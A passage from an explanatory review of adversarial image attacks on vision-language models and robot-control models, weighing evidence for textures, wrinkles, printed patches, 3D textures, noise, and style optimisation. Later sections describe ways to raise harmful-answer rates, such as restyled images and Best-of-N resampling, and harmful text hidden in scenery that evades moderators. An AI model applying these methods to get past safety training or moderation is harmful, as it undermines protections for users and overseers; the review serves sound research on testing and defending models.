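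To improve the texture, the attacker has to differentiate through the rendering step to get the gradient of this average with respect to the texture. Athalye and colleagues point out that simple rendering is linear once the view is fixed. Each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendered image is t(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture, M is a matrix and b is a vector. In each round, the program draws a batch of random views, computes M and b for each, averages the gradients and adjusts the texture. For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting and simulated both camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

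They made 200 textures in simulation, using ten objects and 20 target labels for each. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of random views, although some textures were much less effective. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and was correct in ten. It had classified prints with the original textures correctly every time.

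These are strong results for two objects and one classifier whose gradients the researchers could access. They don't measure refusal, though researchers have since tested rendered textures on VLMs and robots.

The penalty in the EOT objective discourages larger changes without ruling them out, so it is not a norm bound. An attacker with no reason to hide the texture can set c to zero and repaint the whole surface. The penalty also applies to the rendered views, so it does not directly limit the distance between x and x′. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally required a larger change, which makes it hard to keep a painted texture within a small norm bound.

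### Textures taken from other pictures

Texture transfer copies the look of one image onto another without copying its layout. It relies on the internal activations of a vision network that someone has already trained. Each channel in a layer responds to some visual feature, such as an orange patch or a vertical stripe, at every position in the image. If fᵢ(p) is the response of channel i at position p, the Gram matrix has the entries

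Gᵢⱼ = Σ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p), summed over all positions p

An entry in a Gram matrix is large when two features tend to occur in the same places. A photograph of a tiger would have a large entry for "orange" with "stripe", wherever the tiger appeared in the frame, because each entry is summed over all positions. The program changes an image's pixels until its Gram matrices resemble those of a second image. Ordinary style transfer adds a content loss, which keeps the deeper layers' features close to those of the original image so that the objects stay recognisable.

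*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) turned this into an attack called tAdv. To make a classifier see a lighthouse as a nautilus, tAdv takes the texture of a nautilus photograph that resembles the lighthouse in feature space. It then changes the lighthouse image to minimise both the difference in texture and a loss that favours the answer "nautilus". It compares features across adjacent layers instead of within one layer, which gave more natural images. tAdv has no content loss, but the lighthouse stays recognisable because the optimisation starts from its photograph and stops after a few steps.

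tAdv produced the attacker's chosen label for 98% to 99.8% of images on three classifiers whose gradients it could use. The rate was 20% to 35% on classifiers it had not used, compared with 5% to 17% for three earlier attacks. The texture may account for most of the attack's success, since the reported rate was still 99.6% with a stronger texture term and the classifier's loss switched off. That figure needs checking, because the same table lists an identical one for a run with the loss switched on.

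Bhattad and colleagues set no Lp limit on their texture attack, tAdv, but they measured how much it changed the images. The L-infinity distance averaged 0.20 to 0.32 across versions, roughly six to ten times the common budget. Viewers saw an altered image and its original for three seconds and chose the one that looked real. They chose the altered one 41% to 43% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell. When the researchers enlarged an ordinary norm-bounded attack to an L-infinity distance of 0.21, viewers chose its images only 36% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours tAdv, because the enlarged noise was at least as large in L-infinity as the mildest version of tAdv but up to three times as large in L2. The test was also lenient. The team's recolouring attack, cAdv, scored up to 48% on it but failed a stricter test that Fazlija and colleagues ran later.

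The team also attacked a captioning model, an early system that produces text from an image. In their examples, tAdv changed only one word of a caption, replacing it with "dog". They give no success rate, so the examples show only that such attacks are possible.

Other attacks use a style that viewers could attribute to an ordinary cause. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) gives the example of AdvCam, which can hide a perturbation by making a traffic sign look rusty.

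*STAR*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues (Financial Cryptography 2026), presents a more recent attack designed to transfer better between models. It combines the style of an artwork with losses that preserve the photograph's content and edges. Before each update, the program looks for the small disturbance that would most weaken the attack, then improves the image from that point. An image that withstands such disturbances should depend less on the quirks of one model. Luo and colleagues built the attack on ResNet-50 and tested it on five other classifiers, where it succeeded on 84% to 100% of images, averaging 94%. An earlier style-transfer attack, AdvST, averaged 66%. The ablation results are less reliable, because the success rate without the transfer component is 71% in the text but 85% in the accompanying table.

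### A texture is a pattern, not a budget

The sine colouring in Perlin noise gives every pixel a value between −1 and 1. An attacker who multiplies this pattern by 8/255 and adds it to a photograph stays within the common L-infinity budget. Multiplying the same pattern, generated from the same four settings, by 0.3 can change pixels by more than nine times that budget.

A test of textures therefore needs to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of its strength. If a strong texture gets past a model's refusals and PGD at 8/255 does not, the pattern may have made the difference, or PGD might also have worked with the texture's larger budget. Running both attacks at the same budget, then raising it for both, would help distinguish these explanations.

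When a bounded texture beats PGD at the same budget, the norm bound also allowed PGD to use that image, but the PGD search did not find it. In one case from Yan and colleagues, PGD images were built on Inception v3 with a budget of 0.0465 and then tested on VGG-19. VGG-19 mislabelled 29% of them, about the same share that it got wrong with no attack in Co and colleagues' experiment. With Worley noise at the same budget, it mislabelled 62%. The PGD images had been tuned to Inception v3 rather than VGG-19, while the Worley pattern had not been tuned to any model.

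Papers do not always make the perturbation budget clear. Luo and colleagues call STAR unrestricted, but their experimental setup confines the overall perturbation to an L-infinity ball of 16/255. Elsewhere they say they apply this limit when reporting norm-bounded results, and their main tables do not show whether it applied. STAR's success rates are therefore weak evidence about images outside the bound.

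Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS) is a norm-bounded texture attack on VLMs. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tile a small textured patch across the image and control the scale of the pattern with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse detail from fine. They also perturb the vectors that represent the prompt. The attack estimates gradients from the model's responses, using 70,000 queries per run. The paper gives the limit on changes to the image as 8/255 in one part and 16/255 in another.

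Fang and colleagues tested MMAS on four open VLMs, including LLaVA, and scored how closely each response matched a target text in meaning. The attack raised LLaVA's average score from 0.36 to 0.88 on one set of photographs. The texture was only part of the cause, since removing the text perturbation lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.69 on another set of images. An earlier attack that used only a textured image also scored slightly lower than one that used an untextured universal patch.

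In all 12 combinations of task and dataset for LLaVA, MMAS beats the untextured patch by exactly 0.050. Measured scores are rarely this regular, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. The target text in these tests was "I am sorry", and the prompts were ordinary requests for labels, captions and answers to questions. A high score therefore means that MMAS made the model apologise for no reason, which is closer to a needless refusal than to a failure to refuse.

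## Can textures make a model misread an image?

Textures and other surface changes can make a VLM misdescribe a scene, answer questions about it incorrectly or miss text that people can read. They can also make robots fail at simple tasks. Almost any large disturbance makes an image harder to read, so it is difficult to tell how much of the damage comes from the particular pattern. The most useful experiments therefore include random patterns or a norm-bounded attack for comparison.

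### Wrinkles

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, alter a photograph so that it looks as if it were printed on creased cloth or paper. Their program scatters wrinkle centres over the image. A ripple spreads out from each centre and fades with distance, and the program adds up the ripples to make a height map. At distance d from its centre, a ripple contributes

a · φ(d) · e^(−λd)

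where a is its strength, λ sets how quickly it fades, and φ is a wave made from sines and cosines. There are large, medium and small ripples. The program shifts each point of the photograph according to the slope of the height map, then adjusts its brightness according to the height.

The attack has no Lp limit, but it restricts the wrinkle settings to fixed ranges. It searches these ranges with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful settings, combines them and randomly changes them. It tries up to 350 versions of each image. Once a version fools the model, the search favours wrinkled images that score as more similar to the original, but it sets no minimum similarity.

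Hu and colleagues first attacked four versions of CLIP, using 300 photographs. Accuracy fell from 93–98% to 42–66%. They then asked six VLMs questions about the wrinkled photographs and had GPT-4 mark the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with two earlier attacks for comparison.

| VLM | Unaltered | Shadow attack | Lighting attack | Wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 67 | 48 | 45 |
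| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 64 | 43 | 40 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 44 | 19 | 14 |
| BLIP-2, smaller encoder | 63 | 50 | 38 | 32 |
| BLIP-2, larger encoder | 54 | 54 | 33 | 28 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 62 | 44 | 41 |

Captions also got worse, with scores falling by 17 to 40 points. One model's caption added a guitar to a street scene with buses. But the wrinkles beat the lighting attack by only three to six points on question answering, and the comparison included no norm-bounded attack. The images used to test each VLM were also made with the same type of encoder it uses, so the results don't show how well wrinkles transfer to a different type of encoder.

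The wrinkles themselves may lower accuracy more than the search does. A variant labelled "random", which the paper does not define, lowered CLIP's accuracy by 23 to 45 points, compared with 32 to 54 for the full attack. If "random" means wrinkles with randomly chosen settings, the search added only about ten points to the drop.

Darkening may also explain part of the effect. The program multiplies brightness by a base of 0.4 to 0.8 and adds back some of the loss where the height map is high, so the lowest areas lose at least a fifth of their brightness. Hu and colleagues compared ripples of different sizes, but they did not test the warping without the darkening. They also found that giving similarity more weight in the search made the images look less natural and the attack more successful, which is hard to explain because the formula should do the opposite. All the wrinkles were simulated,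 so we don't know how well the attack would work with real creased paper.

### Printed patches and painted objects

Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, printed their patches and photographed them. The attacker chooses a sentence, such as "I don't know", and tries to make the model give it as the answer to an ordinary question. The patch starts as a picture of something like a dog, usually 128 by 128 pixels, and the attack adds noise of up to 16/255 to it. Although this noise is within a small L-infinity limit, pasting the patch over the scene changes the whole image by more than any such limit would allow.

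This black-box attack tries random changes to the patch in each round. It moves the patch towards changes that bring the reply close enough in meaning to the chosen sentence and away from those that don't, using up to 10,000 queries in total.

Two further terms make the patch less conspicuous. The spatial term rewards patches whose pixel values are statistically related to those in neighbouring areas. The spectral term splits the patch and the rest of the image into coarse and fine detail, and rewards patches that lose similar detail to the rest of the image under compression. The program also bends, rotates and relights the patch during the search, much as in expectation over transformation.

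Liu and colleagues tested four older VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. On one set of photographs, LLaVA-1.5 gave exactly the reply the attacker chose 87.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best of three earlier attacks. Across all models and image sets, the rate was 84.5% to 90.1%. With printed patches in 100 camera images, the rate was still 71.5% to 75.7%, but this test didn't compare the attack with any others.

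The visible pattern made little difference on LLaVA-1.5, where patches that started as random noise, a cat or a dog all produced the exact target reply 87% to 88% of the time. This is good evidence that an attacker can control an older VLM's answer with a printed, optimised patch, but there is little evidence here that a natural-looking texture helps, except in hiding the attack.

A flat patch can stop working when the camera moves, so *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the surface of the object a robot has to handle. It attacks vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements instead of text. A typical task is to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate.

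The main technical problem was that the simulator, MuJoCo, can show what a robot's camera would see but cannot compute how a change in an object's texture would affect the image. Without that computation, the attacker can't get a gradient from the robot's movements back to the texture. Chen and colleagues solved this by adding a second renderer, Nvdiffrast, which provides gradients.

1. MuJoCo runs the task and renders the whole scene.
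2. Nvdiffrast renders the target object alone, with its position, the camera and the lighting copied from MuJoCo.
3. The program pastes this object into the MuJoCo scene. If m is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, the combined image is m × object + (1 − m) × scene.
4. The VLA model chooses a movement from the combined image. The program computes how far this movement departs from the one the model would make with the original texture, and follows the gradient back through the object's pixels to increase the difference.
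5. MuJoCo puts the new texture on the object and the task continues.

When there was no attack, the second renderer raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points in any group of tasks.

A robot task can last for hundreds of frames, and a texture that works in one frame may not work in the next, so the program gives more weight to frames where the scene is changing quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping got a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 near the start and end. Chen and colleagues also set colours only at the corners of the triangles that make up the object's surface and blended them in between. This leaves fewer values to choose and makes the texture smoother.

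The table gives average failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks, with 50 trials per task. The noise in the middle column is random and covers the object's surface.

| VLA model | No attack | Random noise | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

Painting the object a plain colour also had a small effect, raising OpenVLA's failure rate by 1.6 to 8.8 points. These controls are strong evidence that the optimised pattern caused most of the failures, rather than the object's unfamiliar look.

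The textures also worked on other models, though less well on models from a different family. Textures built on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail 28% to 37% of the time, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 1% to 6% without an attack.

Under the original conditions, a flat patch caused failure every time, more often than the 3D texture did. But the rate for the patch fell to 67% when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object rotated, while the rate for the 3D texture stayed above 80%. With printed objects and a real robot arm, the 3D texture caused failure in about 67% of trials. The flat patch caused failure in 41% to 51%, or 50% to 57% when the researchers optimised it over many views.

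These textures were still norm-bounded. Chen and colleagues tested budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, applied to the object's texture rather than to the camera image. Failure rates rose with the budget, but even the smallest budget caused a large increase. The 3D texture's advantage in these tests comes much more from staying on the object as the view changes than from making very large changes.

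### Random noise

Some VLA models also fail often under random noise. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a version of OpenVLA to compare six kinds of noise with two patches optimised using the model's gradients. The model failed every task with a patch on the robot's arm, and failed about 75% of the time with a patch that imitated a small object in the scene.

Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount, gave an average failure rate of 48.46%. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, gave 84.87%. The other four kinds of noise averaged 50% to 54%. The paper's text gives 83.3% for one of these, speckle noise, but its table gives 53.81%. The table is probably right, because it lists 83.30% as the result for salt-and-pepper noise on long tasks.

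The study gives no failure rate without noise. Chen and colleagues' figures for OpenVLA provide a rough substitute.

| Condition | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (Chen and colleagues) | 15.6% | 11.8% | 23.6% | 45.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.1% | 66.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Gaussian noise seems to have had little effect on spatial and goal tasks. Its average effect is high mainly because of the object tasks. The comparison is approximate because the noise study ran five trials per task instead of 50 and stopped each one after 200 steps. The step limit itself may have caused some failures.

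Salt-and-pepper noise caused far more failures than Gaussian noise without any optimisation, which fits the earlier point that a texture's effect depends on more than its perturbation budget. The published settings suggest that salt-and-pepper noise changed about 2% of pixels, while Gaussian noise changed nearly all of them, typically by 30 levels out of 255. If so, the salt-and-pepper noise was probably smaller in L2, although it was much larger in L-infinity.

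If scattered black and white dots can stop a robot from completing most of its tasks, a high failure rate under another pattern doesn't show that the pattern was cleverly designed. This weakens claims about attacks that were tested without a random control. Chen and colleagues' result is more convincing because random noise on the same object had so little effect.

### Does it help to leave the norm bound?

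Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, come closest to a direct comparison. Their attack, Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), is designed to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. It adds noise to the original photograph, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. At each step, it slightly changes part of the picture so that several versions of CLIP rate that part as more similar to part of the target picture. The target part starts as a single object and grows to the full image. PSI also uses information from the original photograph throughout, so that the result still looks like the original to a person.

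PSI's changes to an image can act as a texture. To make a model identify a picture of shoes as a giraffe, PSI put faint giraffe-like patterns on the surface of the shoes.

To test the attack, Yao and colleagues asked each model to describe the image in 30 words. GPT-4o then scored how similar the answer was to the tested model's description of the target picture, and the attack succeeded if the score was at least 0.3. This threshold is fairly low, since the two descriptions could still differ a lot, but one early attack reached it only 3.0% of the time on GPT-5.

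In the most prominent result, PSI fooled GPT-5 in 62.8% of cases, compared with 56.5% for an earlier attack called FOA. These figures count only successes in which GPT-5's answer contained no warning, such as a mention of an unnatural overlay. The gap is smaller if we count all successes.

| Attack on GPT-5 | L-infinity budget | All successes | Successes without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA | 16/255 | 75.8% | 56.5% |
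| PSI without diffusion | 12/255 | 65.5% | 47.4% |
| PSI without diffusion | 16/255 | 75.5% | 57.0% |
| Full PSI | None on the final image | 78.6% | 62.8% |

Without diffusion, PSI is an ordinary norm-bounded attack and does about as well as FOA at the same budget. Adding diffusion and removing the bound raised its success rate by 3.1 points, or 5.8 points if warnings count as failures. Gradually changing the target mattered far more. Without that, the success rate was only 22.8%, even with diffusion. An older diffusion-based attack, AdvDiffVLM, reached 13.1%.

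Dropping the norm bound helped a little with fooling GPT-5 and somewhat more with avoiding being flagged as suspicious. It helped more against a BLIP-2 model whose encoder had been trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. PSI succeeded 64.3% of the time on that model, compared with 54.4% for the norm-bounded FOA. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant commercial model in the test, the rates were 21.8% and 14.6%.

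PSI's images were also slightly closer to the originals on LPIPS, with a score of 0.192 compared with FOA's 0.217 (lower is closer). This experiment did not include larger and more obvious textures.

### Words hidden in scenery

A model can also misread an image by overlooking something in it. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) studies images containing harmful text that people can read but an AI moderator may miss. In one kind, a generator arranges the trees or rocks of a landscape to spell out a threat. A norm bound doesn't apply because there is no original photograph to compare the image with.

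The benchmark has 1,700 images and covers nine techniques for hiding text. At least two of three annotators had to be able to read each message. Li and colleagues asked each model to copy out any text it could see and then decide whether the image was safe. The table shows four of the techniques. "Missed" is the share of harmful images that the model called safe, and "read" is the share in which it copied out the harmful text.

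| Technique | GPT-5 missed | GPT-5 read | Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | Gemini 2.5 Pro read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words formed by scenery | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Low contrast | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Handwriting | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Text on everyday objects | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |

The models almost never detected words in scenery, but they often read words on everyday objects, such as receipts or stamps, and still classified the image as safe.

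The reading rates are better evidence about perception than the moderation decisions. GPT-5 called nearly everything safe, including many images whose text it had copied correctly. The main results also lack a control with the same messages in plain type, so they don't show how often GPT-5 would have blocked them undisguised. A reading rate of 0.3% on text that people could read is hard to explain except as a failure to see the text.

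Li and colleagues found that telling the largest Qwen3-VL model to inspect each image in stages did not help with scenery images, where it still missed 99% of the messages. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the benchmark reduced its misses on scenery images from 97.0% to 15.4%, but the model could read only 9.0% of the messages. The researchers infer that it had mostly learned to recognise the style of such images. Fine-tuning also raised the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flagged from 1.6% to 8.2%.

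### Texture bias

One explanation for these failures is texture bias, a tendency to identify things by surface detail and give too little weight to overall shape. The idea comes from work on classifiers by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019). In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, they used style transfer to make images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually named the shape (cat), while standard classifiers usually named the texture (elephant). Training on photographs with randomly altered styles made the classifiers rely more on shape, so the bias came partly from the training data.

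In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that VLMs often relied on shape more than their own vision encoders did, although less than people do. Rewording the prompt could shift the balance between texture and shape. The language model therefore has some influence over which visual cues affect the answer, but it can use only the information that the encoder passes on.

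Li and colleagues think that models misread the landscapes because of texture bias. They suggest that the encoder captures leaves and rocks in detail but loses the large letters they form. This explanation is plausible and fits the failure of step-by-step prompting, but it remains untested because they did not compare different encoders. The models may also have seen very few such images in training.

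The wrinkle attack offers a little more support. When Hu and colleagues used ripples of only one size, small ones generally did more damage than medium or large ones, as we'd expect if the models depended on fine local detail. But small ripples also distort the outlines of objects, so the result doesn't separate the effect of texture from that of shape.

### Misreading and refusing

None of these experiments tested whether a model would comply with a request it should refuse. Hu and colleagues asked ordinary questions about photographs, and Yao and colleagues asked for short descriptions. The VLA models were given harmless household tasks, so their failures didn't violate their safety training.

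Some results can look like refusal failures but are not. Liu and colleagues made four VLMs answer ordinary prompts with "I want to destroy the whole world together". The sentence is alarming, but the user had not asked for anything dangerous and the reply gave no dangerous help. The missed threats in Li and colleagues' benchmark are moderation failures, because the model's task was to label an image and it gave the wrong label.

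Whether misreading an image could weaken a refusal depends on where the harmful part of the request is. If the user types it out, misreading the image gives the model no reason to comply. If it appears only in the image, a model that fails to see it has no reason to refuse, but may also be unable to give a useful answer. A texture causes a refusal failure only if the model understands enough of the request to carry it out and still fails to decline.

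## Do textures and visual styles weaken refusal?

Changing an image's style can make a VLM slightly more likely to give a harmful answer, at least when the attacker has already disguised the request in some other way. The most direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Style Optimization* (CVPR 2026). The paper assumes that a VLM can recognise what an image shows in almost any style but that its safety training works less well in some styles, so a change of style could make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request while leaving it able to carry the request out. The paper tests the claim about safety but gives no scores for how well the models understood the restyled images.

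### Sixteen styles

The researchers used FLUX, an image-editing model, to redraw images from existing attacks in 16 styles. They sorted the styles into four groups and made a separate guess about why each group might work.

| Group | Styles | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and texture | Pencil sketch, charcoal drawing, ink wash painting, black-and-white photo, vintage photo | Surface detail interferes with recognising objects |
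| Geometric distortion | Cubism, abstract, pixel art, low poly, surrealism | Broken-up shapes obscure how objects relate |
| Theme and atmosphere | Cyberpunk, steampunk, vaporwave | A strong mood prepares the model for unsafe content |
| Illustration | 1990s anime, manga, children's book | Safety training may be looser for art |

*Adversarial Style Optimization* ranks the styles on Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, using two existing attacks. It reports that the medium and texture group had the highest attack success rate on both models with both attacks. The most effective single style was charcoal drawing on Qwen3-VL with one attack, and black-and-white photo on GPT-4.1-mini with the other. Making a photo black and white removes colour but adds no texture, so the GPT-4.1-mini result is weak evidence about textures in particular.

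A style can also top this ranking without weakening refusal much. On Qwen3-VL, an attack that spreads harmful content across the text and the image, HIMRD, averaged above 87% success with the medium and texture styles. But it succeeded 87.4% of the time with no style, and the best style reached 89.2%, so the group's average gain was less than two points. The 1990s anime style did clearly worse than the texture styles, so it probably made the attack less successful than leaving the image unchanged. In this case, the ranking may mainly show which styles interfere least with an attack that already works.

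### How much ASR rose

After finding the best style for a model and a set of requests, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the image editor to apply that style in ways that drew fewer refusals and more harmful answers. They call the whole method ASO. The table shows ASR in percent before and after ASO. MM-SafetyBench and VLBreakBench are published collections of harmful requests with images.

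| Requests and existing attack | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, QR Attack | 38.99 → 42.98 | 37.80 → 44.35 | 54.26 → 57.36 | 55.04 → 62.79 |
| MM-SafetyBench, SI Attack | 39.31 → 42.58 | 37.82 → 44.25 | 53.49 → 57.36 | 55.81 → 62.02 |
| MM-SafetyBench, HIMRD | 87.38 → 89.52 | 52.92 → 55.42 | 72.80 → 71.77 | 75.97 → 76.74 |
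| VLBreakBench, IDEATOR | 48.28 → 53.27 | 47.06 → 52.28 | 74.82 → 75.54 | 66.19 → 66.91 |
| VLBreakBench, SI Attack | 49.72 → 53.16 | 48.39 → 51.28 | 75.54 → 77.70 | 58.99 → 65.47 |

ASR rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points across all 20, but several of the gains on the commercial models come from only a few requests. The GPT-4.1-mini figures for QR Attack are consistent with a sample of 129 requests, which would mean that successes rose from 70 to 74. Even if no request changed from success to failure, that increase is too small to rule out chance (an exact paired test gives p = 0.125). The two gains with IDEATOR on the commercial models look like one extra success each. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain with QR Attack looks like ten extra successes, which is harder to attribute to chance.

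Models also give different answers when the same test is repeated. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions three times, without an image and at the setting that should make its answers most consistent. It refused 51%, 54% and 53% of them. A three-point gain on one run of GPT-4.1-mini is about as large as this variation between runs.

The evidence is better for the two open models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The researchers repeated the test five times with QR Attack and IDEATOR, and the ranges for the styled and unstyled images did not overlap. Something about the full method therefore does raise ASR on these models, by about four to seven points with these attacks.

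With QR Attack, some of the largest increases in ASR were in topics where an answer is not obviously a safety failure. In a 13-topic breakdown that appears to be for Qwen3-VL, ASR rose from 34.6% to 43.1% for legal opinions, from 84.3% to 90.2% for political lobbying, and from 55.7% to 61.1% for government decisions. It rose less for fraud (5.2% to 9.7%) and physical harm (21.5% to 23.6%), and stayed at 2.1% for illegal activity and 29.6% for malware. Giving a view on a legal question is much less serious than helping with a fraud, but both count equally towards ASR.

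All these requests came from attacks that already worked some of the time, such as putting part of the request in the picture or scrambling the order of words or image patches. The results show what a style adds when the request is already disguised, but not whether a charcoal drawing would help someone who typed a harmful request openly and attached the picture. They also don't include refusal rates. ASR can rise without the model refusing less often, if it gives harmful replies where it used to give vague, harmless ones.

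### Choosing the style on the test

*Adversarial Style Optimization* reports ASR on the same set of requests that the researchers used to pick the best style and train the editor, and it describes no test on separate requests. This was deliberate, because the researchers wanted to find as many successful images as possible for the requests in that set rather than a style that would generalise. The reported gains are therefore probably higher than the same style would achieve on new requests.

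For the two open models on MM-SafetyBench, the paper separates the gain from picking a style from the gain from training the editor. Picking the best of 16 styles, without training, raised ASR by 1.3 to 2.3 points. Luck could explain much of that. If no style had any effect and every answer were an independent random draw, the best of the 16 styles would still score about two points above the average on about 1,680 requests, a number consistent with the Qwen3-VL percentages. Real variation should be smaller because the requests are the same each time. But without testing on new requests, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that an ordinary style filter weakens refusal.

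Training added another 0.4 to 4.3 points. The number of attempts may matter here; the search allowed up to ten per request. With IDEATOR, the researchers also varied this limit.

| Extra attempts allowed | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.28% | 47.06% |
| 5 | 52.72% | 49.94% |
| 10 | 53.27% | 52.28% |
| 15 | 53.72% | 52.83% |

The figures for zero attempts are identical to the ASR of the original, unstyled images, so the main results compare the originals with styled images that were given up to ten attempts. The paper does not include a run in which the originals were also given ten attempts. This could matter a lot for borderline requests. If a request draws a harmful answer 5% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

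Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, built an attack that makes small random changes to a request and submits each version until the model gives a harmful answer. For text, the changes include random capital letters and shuffled characters. With 10,000 versions per request, the text attack reached an ASR of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. For images, the attack draws the request as a picture and varies how the picture looks, which also got harmful answers from GPT-4o. In text, images and audio, ASR kept rising with the number of versions, roughly along a power law.

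This is good evidence that an attacker who can easily vary an image's appearance and try again will sometimes get past a refusal. It doesn't show that any particular appearance weakens refusal, since each version may just give the attacker another random chance to succeed. To separate the effect of appearance from the effect of repeated attempts, a tester has to submit an unchanged image the same number of times. The same control would help with ASO.

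The ASO paper also doesn't mention running the original images through the editor without a style as a comparison. The editor redraws every image at 512 by 512 pixels, which could blur small text, remove detail or change the image's size. Any of these changes alone might affect the model's answer.

### Plain noise

To test whether style specifically weakens refusal or any disturbance to an image would, the ASO researchers added Gaussian noise to the images from QR Attack. They tried five strengths, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5.

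| Images from QR Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.26% | 38.99% |
| With noise, lowest to highest ASR | 48.03–50.75% | 38.81–40.48% |
| Best style, editor not trained | Not reported | 40.48% |
| Optimised style | 57.36% | 42.98% |

*Adversarial Style Optimization* concludes that coherent styles work and random noise does not. The GPT-4.1-mini results support this, but the percentages for noise don't correspond to whole numbers out of 129 requests, so they may come from a different sample than the 54.26% reported beside them. On Qwen3-VL, the best noise level had the same ASR as the best of 16 untrained styles. Only the trained style beat noise on that model, and it had training and ten attempts, which the noise did not. A fairer test would optimise the noise as well, or compare unoptimised noise with untrained styles on both models.

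Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, found that noise made models less safe. They tested three open VLMs with 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that language models tend to continue with abusive text. They paired each prompt with an unrelated image, either clean or with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. An attack counted as successful if Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored the answer above 0.5 on any of several measures.

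The researchers then fine-tuned each model's vision encoder on a dataset called Robust-VLGuard, which has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones. During training, they added noise of random strength to about 70% of the images. Half of the safety examples have an image that matches the request. The others have an unrelated photograph or no image, because an attacker's picture need not match the text. Training took about three hours on one processor.

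| Model | Clean image | Noisy image | Clean, after training | Noisy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

Before training, noise raised the rate of toxic answers by 2.4 to 9.3 points, though LLaVA's rise is so small that it could be due to chance. After training, the rates were much lower on both kinds of image, and noise made almost no difference to MiniGPT-4's rate.

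The safety examples and the noise were added to training together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The researchers also trained InternVL2 on VLGuard, an older safety dataset, using its original training recipe, which allows a partial comparison. That model gave toxic answers to 27.7% of prompts with clean images, slightly fewer than the model trained on Robust-VLGuard, but to 39.9% with noisy ones. Noise raised its rate by 12.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the version trained on noisy images. This suggests that training with noise helps, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. VLGuard also harmed InternVL2's general ability more. The model's score on a test of everyday visual tasks fell from 59.9 to 42.9 with VLGuard and to 56.2 with Robust-VLGuard.

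The two papers seem to disagree about noise, but they measured quite different things:

- The models differ in age. Wang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, which date from 2023 and 2024. The ASO researchers tested newer models that have probably had more safety training.
- In QR Attack the picture helps to convey the request, so noise can spoil the attack by making the picture harder to read. In the toxicity test the picture is irrelevant, and noise can't spoil anything.
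- The ASO researchers used the HarmBench classifier, which asks whether an answer actually does the harmful thing requested. Perspective API rates how abusive a text sounds. A confused model that writes something crude raises the toxicity rate, even if it was never asked for anything it should refuse.

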